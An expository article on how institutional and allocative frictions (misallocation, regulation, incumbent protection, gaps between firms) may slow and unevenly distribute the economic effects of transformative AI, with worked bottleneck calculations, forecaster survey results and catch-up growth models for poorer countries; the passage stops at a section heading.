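# Institutional and allocative frictions as a brake on the economic impact of transformative AI

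## What frictions are and how they stand between AI and output

Economists call anything that keeps an economy from fully using a technology, apart from the technology itself, a friction. Rules, contracts and habits can all be frictions, and so can a shortage of good managers or a banking system that lends to the wrong firms. Institutional frictions come from laws and organisations, while allocative frictions leave workers and money in places where they produce less than they could elsewhere.

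Frictions may help explain why one economy could gain far more from artificial intelligence (AI) than another, even if a company in Lagos can buy the same AI as a company in Los Angeles. This matters most for transformative AI, which is AI that changes growth and work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists call the spread of a technology to the firms and countries that did not develop it "diffusion". Past diffusion has favoured rich countries. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) plot telegram use in 1900, telephone lines in 1950 and internet use in 2000 against income per person, and richer countries had more of each. They add that the pattern does not show which way the causation runs.

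### Capability, use and output

AI models can be very capable but little used, or widely used but add little to output. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between capability, use and output growth.

One example of AI capability is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. By the next day, the people who build Lean and its mathematical library had certified the result, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean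 community blog, describes their checks.

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American businesses with employees used AI in any part of their work, according to a consultant's tabulation of Census Bureau data (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 2026). Every two weeks the Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). In October it changed "Artificial Intelligence" in the question to "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, but the share hardly moved, from 24.6% in the last survey before the change to 24.2% in the first one after it. Other counts are higher, partly because some track payments within one company's sample and others rely on respondents who often work at very large firms (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

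The contrast between the theorem and the survey answer suggests that AI moves fast where it meets little friction, although the two measure different things and few businesses need to prove theorems. AI meets very little friction in mathematics, since a proof needs no licence or customers and a program can check it overnight. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to satisfy a regulator and retrain its staff, and somebody has to decide who pays when the model gets a claim wrong.

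The 25% figure also doesn't measure how deeply firms use AI, which economists call the intensity of use. A firm counts if it reports any use in a two-week period, whether it drafted an email with AI or rebuilt its whole operation around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same Census survey, finds that 57% of firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

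Firms can use AI without producing more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which is less than half a percent a year and far from transformative. Executives' impressions are a rough measure, since a manager could easily miss a one percent gain, and the survey predates the models of late 2026.

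Such a delay can have benign causes. A briefing on AI and growth by the Washington think tank Brookings (2026) describes a "productivity J-curve". Firms first spend money and time on data, training and reorganisation, which lowers their measured productivity, and the returns come later. Gains in single jobs also shrink when spread over a whole economy. Brookings cites a field study in which an AI tool raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15% on average. If support work made up one in fifty hours worked across the economy, a gain of that size would add 0.3% to national output. Some early results were negative. In one trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025.

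### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Two measures of productivity recur in this debate, and AI can move one without the other.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Suppose a bakery's staff work a total of 400 hours a week and add $20,000 of value to the flour and fuel the bakery buys. Their labour productivity is $50 an hour. If a new oven lets them add $21,200 in the same hours, their productivity rises by 6%, to $53.

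Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It is the part of output that the quantity of inputs does not explain. Economists estimate its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, often about a third and two thirds. If the oven added 9% to the bakery's stock of equipment, capital accounts for a third of 9%, or 3 points of the 6% rise in output, and the other 3 points are TFP growth. If the oven had added 18%, capital would account for the entire rise, and TFP would not have grown even though the staff would still produce $53 an hour.

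The distinction matters for AI because data centres and chips are capital, so a country can raise its labour productivity for a while just by buying many of them. Frictions, by contrast, tend to lower TFP, because workers and machines stuck in a badly run firm still count in full as inputs while producing less than they could.

### Four frictions and one firm

A firm can gain a lot from AI without much effect on national output. Suppose a country has 100 firms that prepare accounts for small businesses. Each employs 100 people and adds $10 million of value a year, so the industry produces $1 billion. One firm, Harbour, rebuilds its work around AI and doubles what each employee produces. If customers buy all the extra work at the old price, Harbour's output rises from $10 million to $20 million, but the industry's rises by only 1%.

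The industry's output can rise by much more than 1% in two ways. Workers and money can move to Harbour, and if it grew until it employed half of the industry's 10,000 staff, the industry would produce $1.5 billion. Or the other firms can adopt Harbour's methods, and if they all caught up, the industry would produce $2 billion. Frictions can prevent either change, and some prevent even Harbour's own gain.

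**Misallocation** is labour or capital employed in firms where it produces less than it would in others. Harbour wants to hire, but the local banks lend only against property, and it owns none. The payroll tax also jumps for firms with more than 100 staff. Economists call such a tax or credit limit a wedge, because it makes a firm hire or invest more or less than its productivity warrants. Harbour stays at 100 people, the 4,900 others who would have joined it go on producing half as much as they could, and the country loses $490 million of output a year. The more AI raises Harbour's productivity above its rivals', the more output the country loses for each worker who can't move there.

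**Regulation** can keep AI from raising Harbour's output. Suppose the law requires a licensed accountant to check and sign every set of accounts, and Harbour's twenty licensed accountants already spend their whole week doing so. AI speeds up the drafting, but the extra drafts wait to be checked, so Harbour completes no more accounts than before. Harbour could raise its output per hour by dismissing most of the people who used to write the drafts, but national output would rise only once those people were producing something elsewhere.

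The rule may still be a good one, since wrong accounts can ruin a client. Calling a rule a friction means only that it limits the use of a technology. Rules can also speed up adoption. Brookings notes that firms hesitate to use AI widely where mistakes carry legal risk, and suggests that shared standards could reassure them by clarifying what buyers and sellers must each do. It concedes that evidence for this effect is limited.

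**Protection of incumbents** means arrangements that shield established firms from newcomers. If Harbour is two years old and the government, the industry's biggest customer, hires only accountants that have traded for ten years, Harbour cannot win that work at any price. The older firms lose no customers to Harbour, so they have little reason to copy it. Protection therefore hinders both the growth of newer firms and the spread of their methods to older ones. It is also hard to tell apart from ordinary regulation, because the same licence can shield clients from errors and accountants from competition. On a related problem, Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that larger firms are more likely to have political connections and to survive, but less likely to innovate.

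**Gaps between firms** can remain after every legal barrier has gone. Economists call the most productive firms in an industry frontier firms and the rest laggards. The other 99 firms subscribe to the same AI as Harbour, but their records are on paper and nobody in charge has redesigned how the work gets done, so the staff use the AI to tidy up emails. A survey would show that all 100 firms use AI, but output would have risen by the same 1%. Management seems to matter here. British firms in the top tenth for management practices were far more likely to adopt advanced technologies than those in the bottom tenth, according to the Brookings briefing, although well-run firms may have other advantages that make adoption easier.

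The assumption that small businesses would want twice as many accounts is generous. If they did not, the industry would need fewer people, and the country's gain would depend on how easily accountants found useful work in other industries. That makes movement between firms even more important. It helps explain why Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, warn that gains in particular firms or sectors may not add up to equal gains for the economy.

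### Common and unequal frictions

A friction that all countries share slows them all without changing their relative positions. If every country requires an accountant's signature, every country's Harbour stalls at the same point. A friction that is heavier in one country than in another makes the two diverge, even though both have the same AI.

How far apart two countries end up depends on how easily the slower one can copy the leader. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a country behind the technological frontier can improve quickly by adopting existing inventions, and the further behind it is, the more there is to adopt. Weak management, barriers to adoption, distorted institutions and scarce credit all slow the copying. A country with these problems falls behind only until there is enough left to copy for it to match the leader's growth rate. After that it keeps growing at that rate but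 stays permanently poorer.

A calculation much simpler than their model shows roughly how much frictions can matter. Suppose the leader's productivity grows at a rate *g* each year, and a follower closes a fixed share *c* of its remaining gap each year. In the long run, the follower settles at a fraction *c* / (*c* + *g*) of the leader's productivity. If the leader grows at 2% a year, a follower with light frictions that closes 8% of its gap each year ends up at 80% of the leader's level, while one with heavy frictions that closes only 2% ends up at 50%.

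If AI raises the leader's growth to 6% and nothing else changes, the follower with light frictions settles at 57% of the leader's productivity and the one with heavy frictions at 25%. The first is then 2.3 times as productive as the second, up from 1.6 times. The same frictions leave a follower further behind when the leader grows faster.

Both numbers in the formula are open to dispute. The leader's growth may fall well short of 6%, because the leader also faces frictions. The share of the gap that a follower closes may not stay fixed if AI makes copying easier.

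Some early evidence suggests that countries will gain unequally from AI, though it does not isolate the effect of frictions. Gambacorta and colleagues studied 16 industries in 56 economies and found that the industries most exposed to generative AI grew faster in countries better prepared for it, as judged by digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The estimated short-run boost to growth was about a third smaller on average in emerging economies than in advanced ones. The data cover a single year of growth, from 2022 to 2023, when most generative AI tools were new. Part of the difference also reflects what countries produce, since an economy with many farms and few offices would gain less from today's AI even without frictions.

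### Three views of what frictions will do

The main views differ over which of these effects will dominate, though the groups that hold them are loose. Many economists who study productivity and past technologies expect frictions to slow AI's effect in every country, including the leading ones, because organisations and laws change more slowly than software. Development economists and researchers at international institutions more often stress that frictions are heavier in some countries than in others, and so expect AI to widen the gaps between them. People at AI companies, and forecasters who think growth could become explosive, are more inclined to expect capable AI to overcome the frictions, either by doing the work of scarce managers and specialists or by making it too damaging not to change.

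## The view that frictions will slow AI's effect in every country

Most people who expect AI to have a slow effect on the economy still accept that it will be very capable. Tyler Cowen (2025), an economist at George Mason University, ends his list of reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* by stressing that none of them depends on pessimism about AI models. He and others who share his view point to obstacles between a capable model and higher output. Some are rules, which a government could change. Others are limits of the technology, such as AI's mistakes or the jobs it can't do, which only better AI or a new way of working would remove. Arguments for slow growth usually combine the two, although technical limits aren't strictly frictions and need different remedies from rules.

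### Permits, politics and slow organisations

In his 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado asked, "What if AI changes everything except the economy?" He went through the economy industry by industry, because only large industries can move national productivity much. He wrote that the biggest driver of housing costs in large cities is land-use policy, which is a matter of local politics. Solar farms, pipelines and transmission lines face years of delay and lawsuits. The Biden administration had opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. He expected AI to transform media, because nobody needs a permit to publish, but media makes up perhaps 2% of world output.

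Dourado's argument is almost entirely about rules and politics. He had once expected the internet to break the estate agents' cartel, but agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes. His main doubt about the technology in these four industries was whether construction robots would be worth their cost.

The essay gives examples, most of them American, but doesn't estimate how much of each industry's cost comes from the rules. Part of its argument wouldn't apply to a country that approved power lines in one year instead of ten, so the essay is better evidence that AI will disappoint in the United States than that it will disappoint everywhere.

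Cowen's list covers more than law. Governments and the industries they subsidise, such as universities, already make up a big part of the economy, and he expects them to adopt AI late or badly. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would get new drugs only as fast as the US Food and Drug Administration could approve them. Staff who hate AI, slow adopters and scarce energy can hold up output even without a regulator.

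Cowen also borrows the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the worst performer sets the level for the whole team. Once AI is good, the worst performers will be the people who work with it, and making the AI even smarter won't help them much. Changing the law wouldn't remove this limit, though a firm could avoid it by taking the people out of the process.

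Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, which would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. As support, he notes that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread and that growth in North America has usually stayed close to 2% a year, whatever new technologies arrived. But he expects AI to spread faster than electricity, and he admits that he can't explain why growth is so smooth.

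The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that many "speed limits" separate a new AI capability from its economic effect. In their newsletter of the same name, they divide the path into four stages. A lab develops a capability, a company builds a product on it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it. Building the product is partly a technical problem, since customers need a model they can rely on. Changing organisations and laws is a coordination problem, and Kapoor and Narayanan find its pace much harder to predict than the pace at which people change their habits. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

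They conclude that AI's effects will be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that the effects will take decades. They think even AI that improved its own design wouldn't change this, because the limits lie outside the AI.

### The cost of checking

Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, describes a bottleneck that AI itself creates. Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, contrasts AI with earlier software. A spreadsheet could pass on a bad number, but it didn't invent arithmetic. AI writes text and code that can be wrong and still look right. In any job where somebody answers for the result, its output is therefore "a draft that must be checked", and the checker needs the very expertise that AI was meant to make unnecessary.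 Frey calls this cost the verification tax:

net gain = time saved in drafting − time spent checking

If AI saves a lawyer six hours of drafting and checking the draft takes four, the firm gains two hours. If the errors are hard to spot and checking takes seven, the firm loses an hour. This would explain why an AI tool helped customer support staff, whose standard answers are easy to judge, but slowed experienced software developers, who spent much of their time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Skipping the check can let errors through. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found the errors.

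Better models could make plausible errors rarer, but accountability requirements come from rules and professional norms. A federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research, and this requirement would apply even if the AI never made a mistake. Frey nonetheless wants more arrangements of this kind, including audit trails and clear standards of diligence, because he thinks companies will need them before AI agents can safely move money or file paperwork.

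Checking AI's work takes people much less effort where a program can do it, as Lean did for the Riemann proof. No such program exists for a legal strategy or a diagnosis. Frey also warns that firms that use AI instead of hiring junior lawyers and analysts may eventually have nobody experienced enough to check its work.

### How much a bottleneck holds back

Suppose a product costs $100 to make. AI can do $60 worth of the work for $6, and it leaves the other $40 unchanged.

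If every unit needs the two parts in fixed proportions, as every car needs one engine and one body, the cost per unit falls to $6 + $40 = $46. A budget that used to buy 100 units now buys 217, so output rises 2.2-fold. Even if AI did its part for free, each unit would still cost $40, so output could rise at most 2.5-fold.

Now suppose producers can partly replace one part with the other and always spend 60% of their budget on the work AI does. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case. The same budget then buys ten times as much of AI's part and the same amount of the other part. Output rises about fourfold (10^0.6), and it would keep rising without limit if AI's part kept getting cheaper.

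The gap widens with each improvement. If AI's part became ten times cheaper again, output would rise another fourfold in the Cobb-Douglas case. With fixed proportions it would rise by only 13%, because AI's part had already shrunk to $6 of a $46 cost. The part that AI can't improve has grown from 40% of spending to 87%. Economists call this shift in spending towards whatever improves slowly Baumol's cost disease, and Cowen puts it first on his list. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the standard example of televisions and food, which became cheap but are poor substitutes for health care and education, which now take a larger share of income.

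The answer turns on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one part replaces the other. If the price of one part falls by 1% relative to the other, producers use σ% more of it relative to the other. With fixed proportions σ is 0, and in the Cobb-Douglas case it is 1. For any other value, the gain in this example is:

output gain = (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

| Elasticity (σ) | AI's part ten times cheaper | AI's part free |
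|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.9-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.0-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 6.4-fold | no limit |

Free architectural drawings don't help a builder who lacks a permit, because drawings can't replace a permit. A publisher with cheap machine translation, however, can employ fewer translators, because the software does the same job.

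All these figures hold only if the workers and money AI frees move into the work it can't do. If they can't move, the gain shrinks, and if the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions, it disappears, as it did when Harbour's extra drafts had to wait for a licensed accountant. Rules can therefore hold output back both by keeping AI out of some work and by keeping the people it displaces from taking up that work.

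The fixed-proportions formula is the same as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to aviation, guessing that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds the industry back. The rest includes prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulation, new factories and pilot retraining. On that guess, even perfect AI would speed the industry up only about 1.4-fold (1 divided by 0.7). Physical tests would take time whatever a country's laws.

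### Weak links across the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend the same reasoning to the whole American economy. They treat production as many tasks, all essential, and set σ at 0.3. They call the tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output, however much the economy produces of the others.

Their evidence for a low σ includes the history of computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the height of the dot-com boom to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted their spending towards them as they got cheaper. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour also tend to find values well below 1. Long-run values could be higher,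 since firms can eventually redesign their work to need less of whatever is scarce.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate how much GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces) would rise if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and automating all of it this way would raise GDP by less than 1%. Automating cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise it by only 18%. These estimates hold output in the rest of the economy fixed, so they leave out whatever the displaced workers go on to produce. If those workers moved into the remaining tasks and raised output there by half, in line with the share of income they used to earn, the gain would be nearly 80%. The gain therefore depends a lot on how freely people can change jobs.

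Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

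So weak links delay rapid growth but don't rule it out, and the pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumed pace of automation. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticizes the pessimistic result and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

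The model leaves out permits and licences. Its weak links are tasks that machines can't yet do more cheaply than people, so its argument is about technology. A law that reserved a task for people would add a weak link that no improvement in machines could remove. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links may also bring AI's dangers sooner than its benefits, since breaking a single link can do great damage.

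### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on AI and the American economy that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast GDP growth overall, and then under a scenario of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do, though firms may not yet have adopted it.

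| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the overall forecasts imply very little change. They are still higher than most others. Of nine official and private forecasts for 2025–29, eight lay between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%. In a 2025 Clark Center poll of leading economists, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

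The economists in the Institute's survey most often attributed their caution to the time technologies take to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. The survey closed before AI's mathematical results of late 2026, and the same people might now think rapid progress more likely. But that alone wouldn't change their forecasts much, since the median economist expected only 3.5% growth in the late 2040s even with rapid progress. American growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, so these economists are predicting that AI better than people at most tasks would produce a weaker boom than the post-war one, even after two decades to spread.

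The respondents were far from certain of this. Under rapid progress, the median economist put the plausible range for 2045–49 at 1% to 7%, and the median AI expert at 2.3% to 9.3%. Even the top of the AI experts' range is well below the 30% annual growth in world output above which Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) calls growth explosive. Karger and colleagues found that long-run disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly attributes the divide largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth.

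Fewer than 150 of the almost 4,900 experts the Institute approached completed the survey, so the sample may not be typical. GDP is also an incomplete measure of what AI might bring. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that better health and clean energy from AI-based research will matter more to human well-being than faster growth.

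### The reward for removing a bottleneck

The main objection to the slow view is that a bottleneck raises the reward for removing it. In the $100 example, halving the cost of the $40 part before AI would have lowered the total to $80 and raised output by 25%. Once AI has cut the cost of the other part to $6, the same halving lowers the total from $46 to $26 and raises output by 77%. Companies and governments would then have about three times as much to gain from reducing the bottleneck, and AI might help them do it.

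Whether anyone removes a bottleneck depends on who gains from removing it. An engineer who automates a difficult task can sell the solution. But if the bottleneck is a permit or a licence, the people who control it often gain from keeping it scarce. Accountants whose signatures the law requires can charge more once drafting is nearly free, and homeowners who dislike new flats don't share in the profits of building them. Because a legal bottleneck also becomes more valuable to its defenders, the objection that rising rewards will lead people to remove bottlenecks is stronger for technical limits than for legal ones.

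Critics can also point to the poor record of predictions that AI would improve slowly. Dourado himself doubted in 2023 that a model trained to predict the next word could produce anything far above the average. Three years later, a mathematician working with such a model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics who misjudged what AI could do may also be misjudging how fast it will spread.

But a person can be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about its deployment, because they depend on different things. A few companies with enough money and chips can push capability forward, and every user gets the new model at once. Deployment depends on decisions by millions of firms, courts and local councils, and releasing a new model doesn't change rules such as building codes. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI up to 2026.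 Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. Dourado recalls watching an online video as a teenager at about one frame per second and deciding that the technology would never work. He was wrong, but he thinks he would have been right to say that online video would never add much to economic growth.

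Better AI weakens the parts of the case that rest on technical limits, such as Frey's point about plausible errors, much more than the parts that rest on permits and slow organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis. Evidence against it would have to come from deployment, for example if hospitals, builders and power companies reorganised around AI within a few years of being able to.

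## The view that frictions will widen the gaps between countries

If AI speeds up growth in the leading economies, a delay of the same length can leave a poorer country much further behind. Suppose the poorer country follows exactly the same path as the leader ten years later, and ends up using the technology just as well. If the leader grows at 2% a year, it will be 1.2 times as rich as the follower (1.02^10). If it grows at 18% a year, it will be 5.2 times as rich (1.18^10).

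The Industrial Revolution had a similar effect, opening a gap between the industrialising countries and the rest that historians call the Great Divergence. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) puts income per person in Mali at roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and roughly a twenty-fifth today, though the 1800 figure is a guess from estimates for West Africa.

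In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI would bring a second Great Divergence if it proved as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The Council doesn't make a forecast, but it points out that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years, so AI would have to reverse a trend. It also reports that private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the whole European Union.

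The Council's economists collect estimates of AI's effect on GDP that range from about 1% in total after ten years to growth of 45% a year. If AI adds 7% to GDP over a decade, a country that misses all of it ends the decade about 7% behind. At 45% growth, a ten-year delay would make the leader 41 times as rich as the follower. But the 45% estimate depends on machines being able to do every human task, and the Council's economists leave such AI out of their analysis, which excludes the case in which divergence would matter most.

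### A model of late automation

The comparison with Mali comes from Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. His post, which also appeared on the blog ChatGDP, quantifies the cost of a delay in that extreme case. The mathematics is in his technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026).

His model treats production as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a lorry or filing a tax return. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. If machines do a share *f* of the tasks, output is:

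output = (K / *f*)^*f* × (L / (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers. When machines do few tasks, adding more of them achieves little, because people still have to do the rest of the work. Doubling the machines raises output by 23% if *f* is 0.3 and by 87% if *f* is 0.9. Once machines do everything, including building more machines, doubling them doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as it can reinvest. Latham-Proença borrows a calculation by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests 56% of its output, and a tenth of the machinery wears out annually. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18% a year, which he uses as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

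In the model, AI makes machines steadily cheaper for what they can do, and each task switches to machines when they become cheaper than people. A few tasks are very easy to automate, most are of middling difficulty and a few are very hard, so the share that machines do follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Latham-Proença assumes that this takes 15 years in the leading economies and that growth there rises from 2% to 18% along the way, with most of the increase coming late. When machines do half of the work that people used to do, growth is still only 7.7%.

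Poorer countries follow the same curve later, because machines cost more there relative to workers. The lag depends on how large that cost disadvantage is and how quickly machines get cheaper:

lag in years = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less attractive in the poorer country, their cost has to fall tenfold before the same task switches to machines there. That takes 3.3 halvings, or about ten years if costs halve every three years, which is the lag Latham-Proença uses. He checks it against the internet and mobile phones, which reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, adding a few years because poor countries then used them less.

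The income gap follows from the lag and from AI's boost to growth, which is 16 percentage points a year in this scenario. Once both countries have finished the curve:

income without the lag ÷ income with it = e^(boost × lag) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

This compares a developing country's income with what it would have been without the delay, not with American income, so the country's ordinary growth cancels out. In the central scenario, 25 years after the takeoff begins, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of its level without the delay. These countries have 5.4 billion people, and the income they miss over the 25 years is worth about $1.2 quadrillion today, or eleven years of current world output.

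In this scenario, these countries would still get much richer, but much later than they could have. Starting from today's average of $4,200 per person, the model's formulas give about $22,000 after 25 years with the lag and about $108,000 without it.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the settings:

| Setting | AI's boost to growth (points a year) | Income without the lag ÷ income with it |
|---|---|---|
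| Central scenario | 16 | 5.0 |
| Lag of 5 years | 16 | 2.2 |
| Lag of 20 years | 16 | 24.5 |
| Machines take over only half of human tasks | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Machines take over three quarters | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Growth of 10% under full automation | 8 | 2.2 |
| Growth of 30% under full automation | 28 | 16.4 |

Economists who doubt that AI will speed up growth much have little reason to fear this divergence. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid AI progress to add one percentage point to annual American growth by the late 2040s. A country that gets that extra point ten years late loses about 10% of its income. The weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe would also make the gap smaller than the one Latham-Proença's formula gives, because the formula is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which bottlenecks hold output back much less.

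In this model, faster AI progress can narrow the final gap between countries. If machine costs halved every year and a half instead of every three years, poorer countries would overcome the same cost disadvantage in five years, and the final gap would be 2.2-fold instead of fivefold. The takeoff in the leading countries would also be shorter, so a quick takeoff doesn't by itself leave followers further behind, though high growth afterward does, as does anything that stops the lag from shrinking.

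Other models of catching up imply a shorter lag when the leader speeds up. In the copying formula from the first section, a follower that closes 8% of its gap each year is about 11 years behind when the leader grows at 2%. When the leader grows at 18%, the follower is only six or seven years behind, because a wider gap leaves it more to copy. The gap still widens, but the leader is then about three times as rich as the follower, instead of five times as rich under the more pessimistic assumption of a fixed ten-year lag.

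### Why poorer countries would automate later

In the Coefficient Giving post, Latham-Proença gives four reasons for the lag. The most familiar is that rich economies do more of the work AI is already good at. Banking, law, software and consulting make up a large part of American output, while Mali depends much more on farming and mining. He leaves this difference out of the formula because it changes which tasks a country does, not what each task costs.

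He also expects poor countries to be short of capital. Robots, drones and self-driving lorries are expensive, and firms in poor countries borrow at higher interest rates. If AI made investment in the leading economies very profitable, savings from other countries would probably flow there, raising poor countries' interest rates further. Even software is expensive to use at scale, although anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

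Low wages also delay automation. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. If both workers produced the same amount, the Malawian employer's disadvantage would be 32.5-fold and automation would lag by 15 years. But workers in Malawi often produce less in a year, so labour costs per unit of output differ much less than wages do.

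Finally, machines depend on other things, such as reliable electricity, internet connections, data and managers who can reorganise a firm. A Chinese carmaker can add a smarter robot to a production line that already has hundreds, whereas Zambia would have to build the car factory first.

Only part of this gap comes from friction. Expensive credit, unreliable power and a shortage of managers are frictions because they keep a country from using technology that would otherwise be profitable. Low wages also delay adoption, but an employer in Lilongwe who keeps a $2,000 worker instead of a $50,000 robot is making the right choice, and would make it even under perfect institutions. Suppose a country's tenfold disadvantage came from labour that is four times cheaper and machines that cost two and a half times more to put to work. Reforms that eliminated the extra cost of machines would shorten the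 ten-year lag by about four years. The other six would remain until wages rose or machines got cheaper.

Frictions in the leading countries could narrow the gap, because it depends on how much longer poorer countries are delayed than richer ones. If Dourado is right about American permits and lawsuits, the United States might take years longer to automate than its technology allows. If rules delayed America by four years and a poorer country by none, a ten-year lag would shrink to six, and the gap would fall from fivefold to 2.6-fold. Latham-Proença finds this plausible but doesn't expect it to outweigh his four reasons for expecting a wider gap. He thinks competition between America, China and Europe will discourage them from regulating AI heavily. Even if rich democracies did, he expects the Gulf states or Russia, which are better placed to automate, to benefit more than the poorest countries.

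### Followers that never finish

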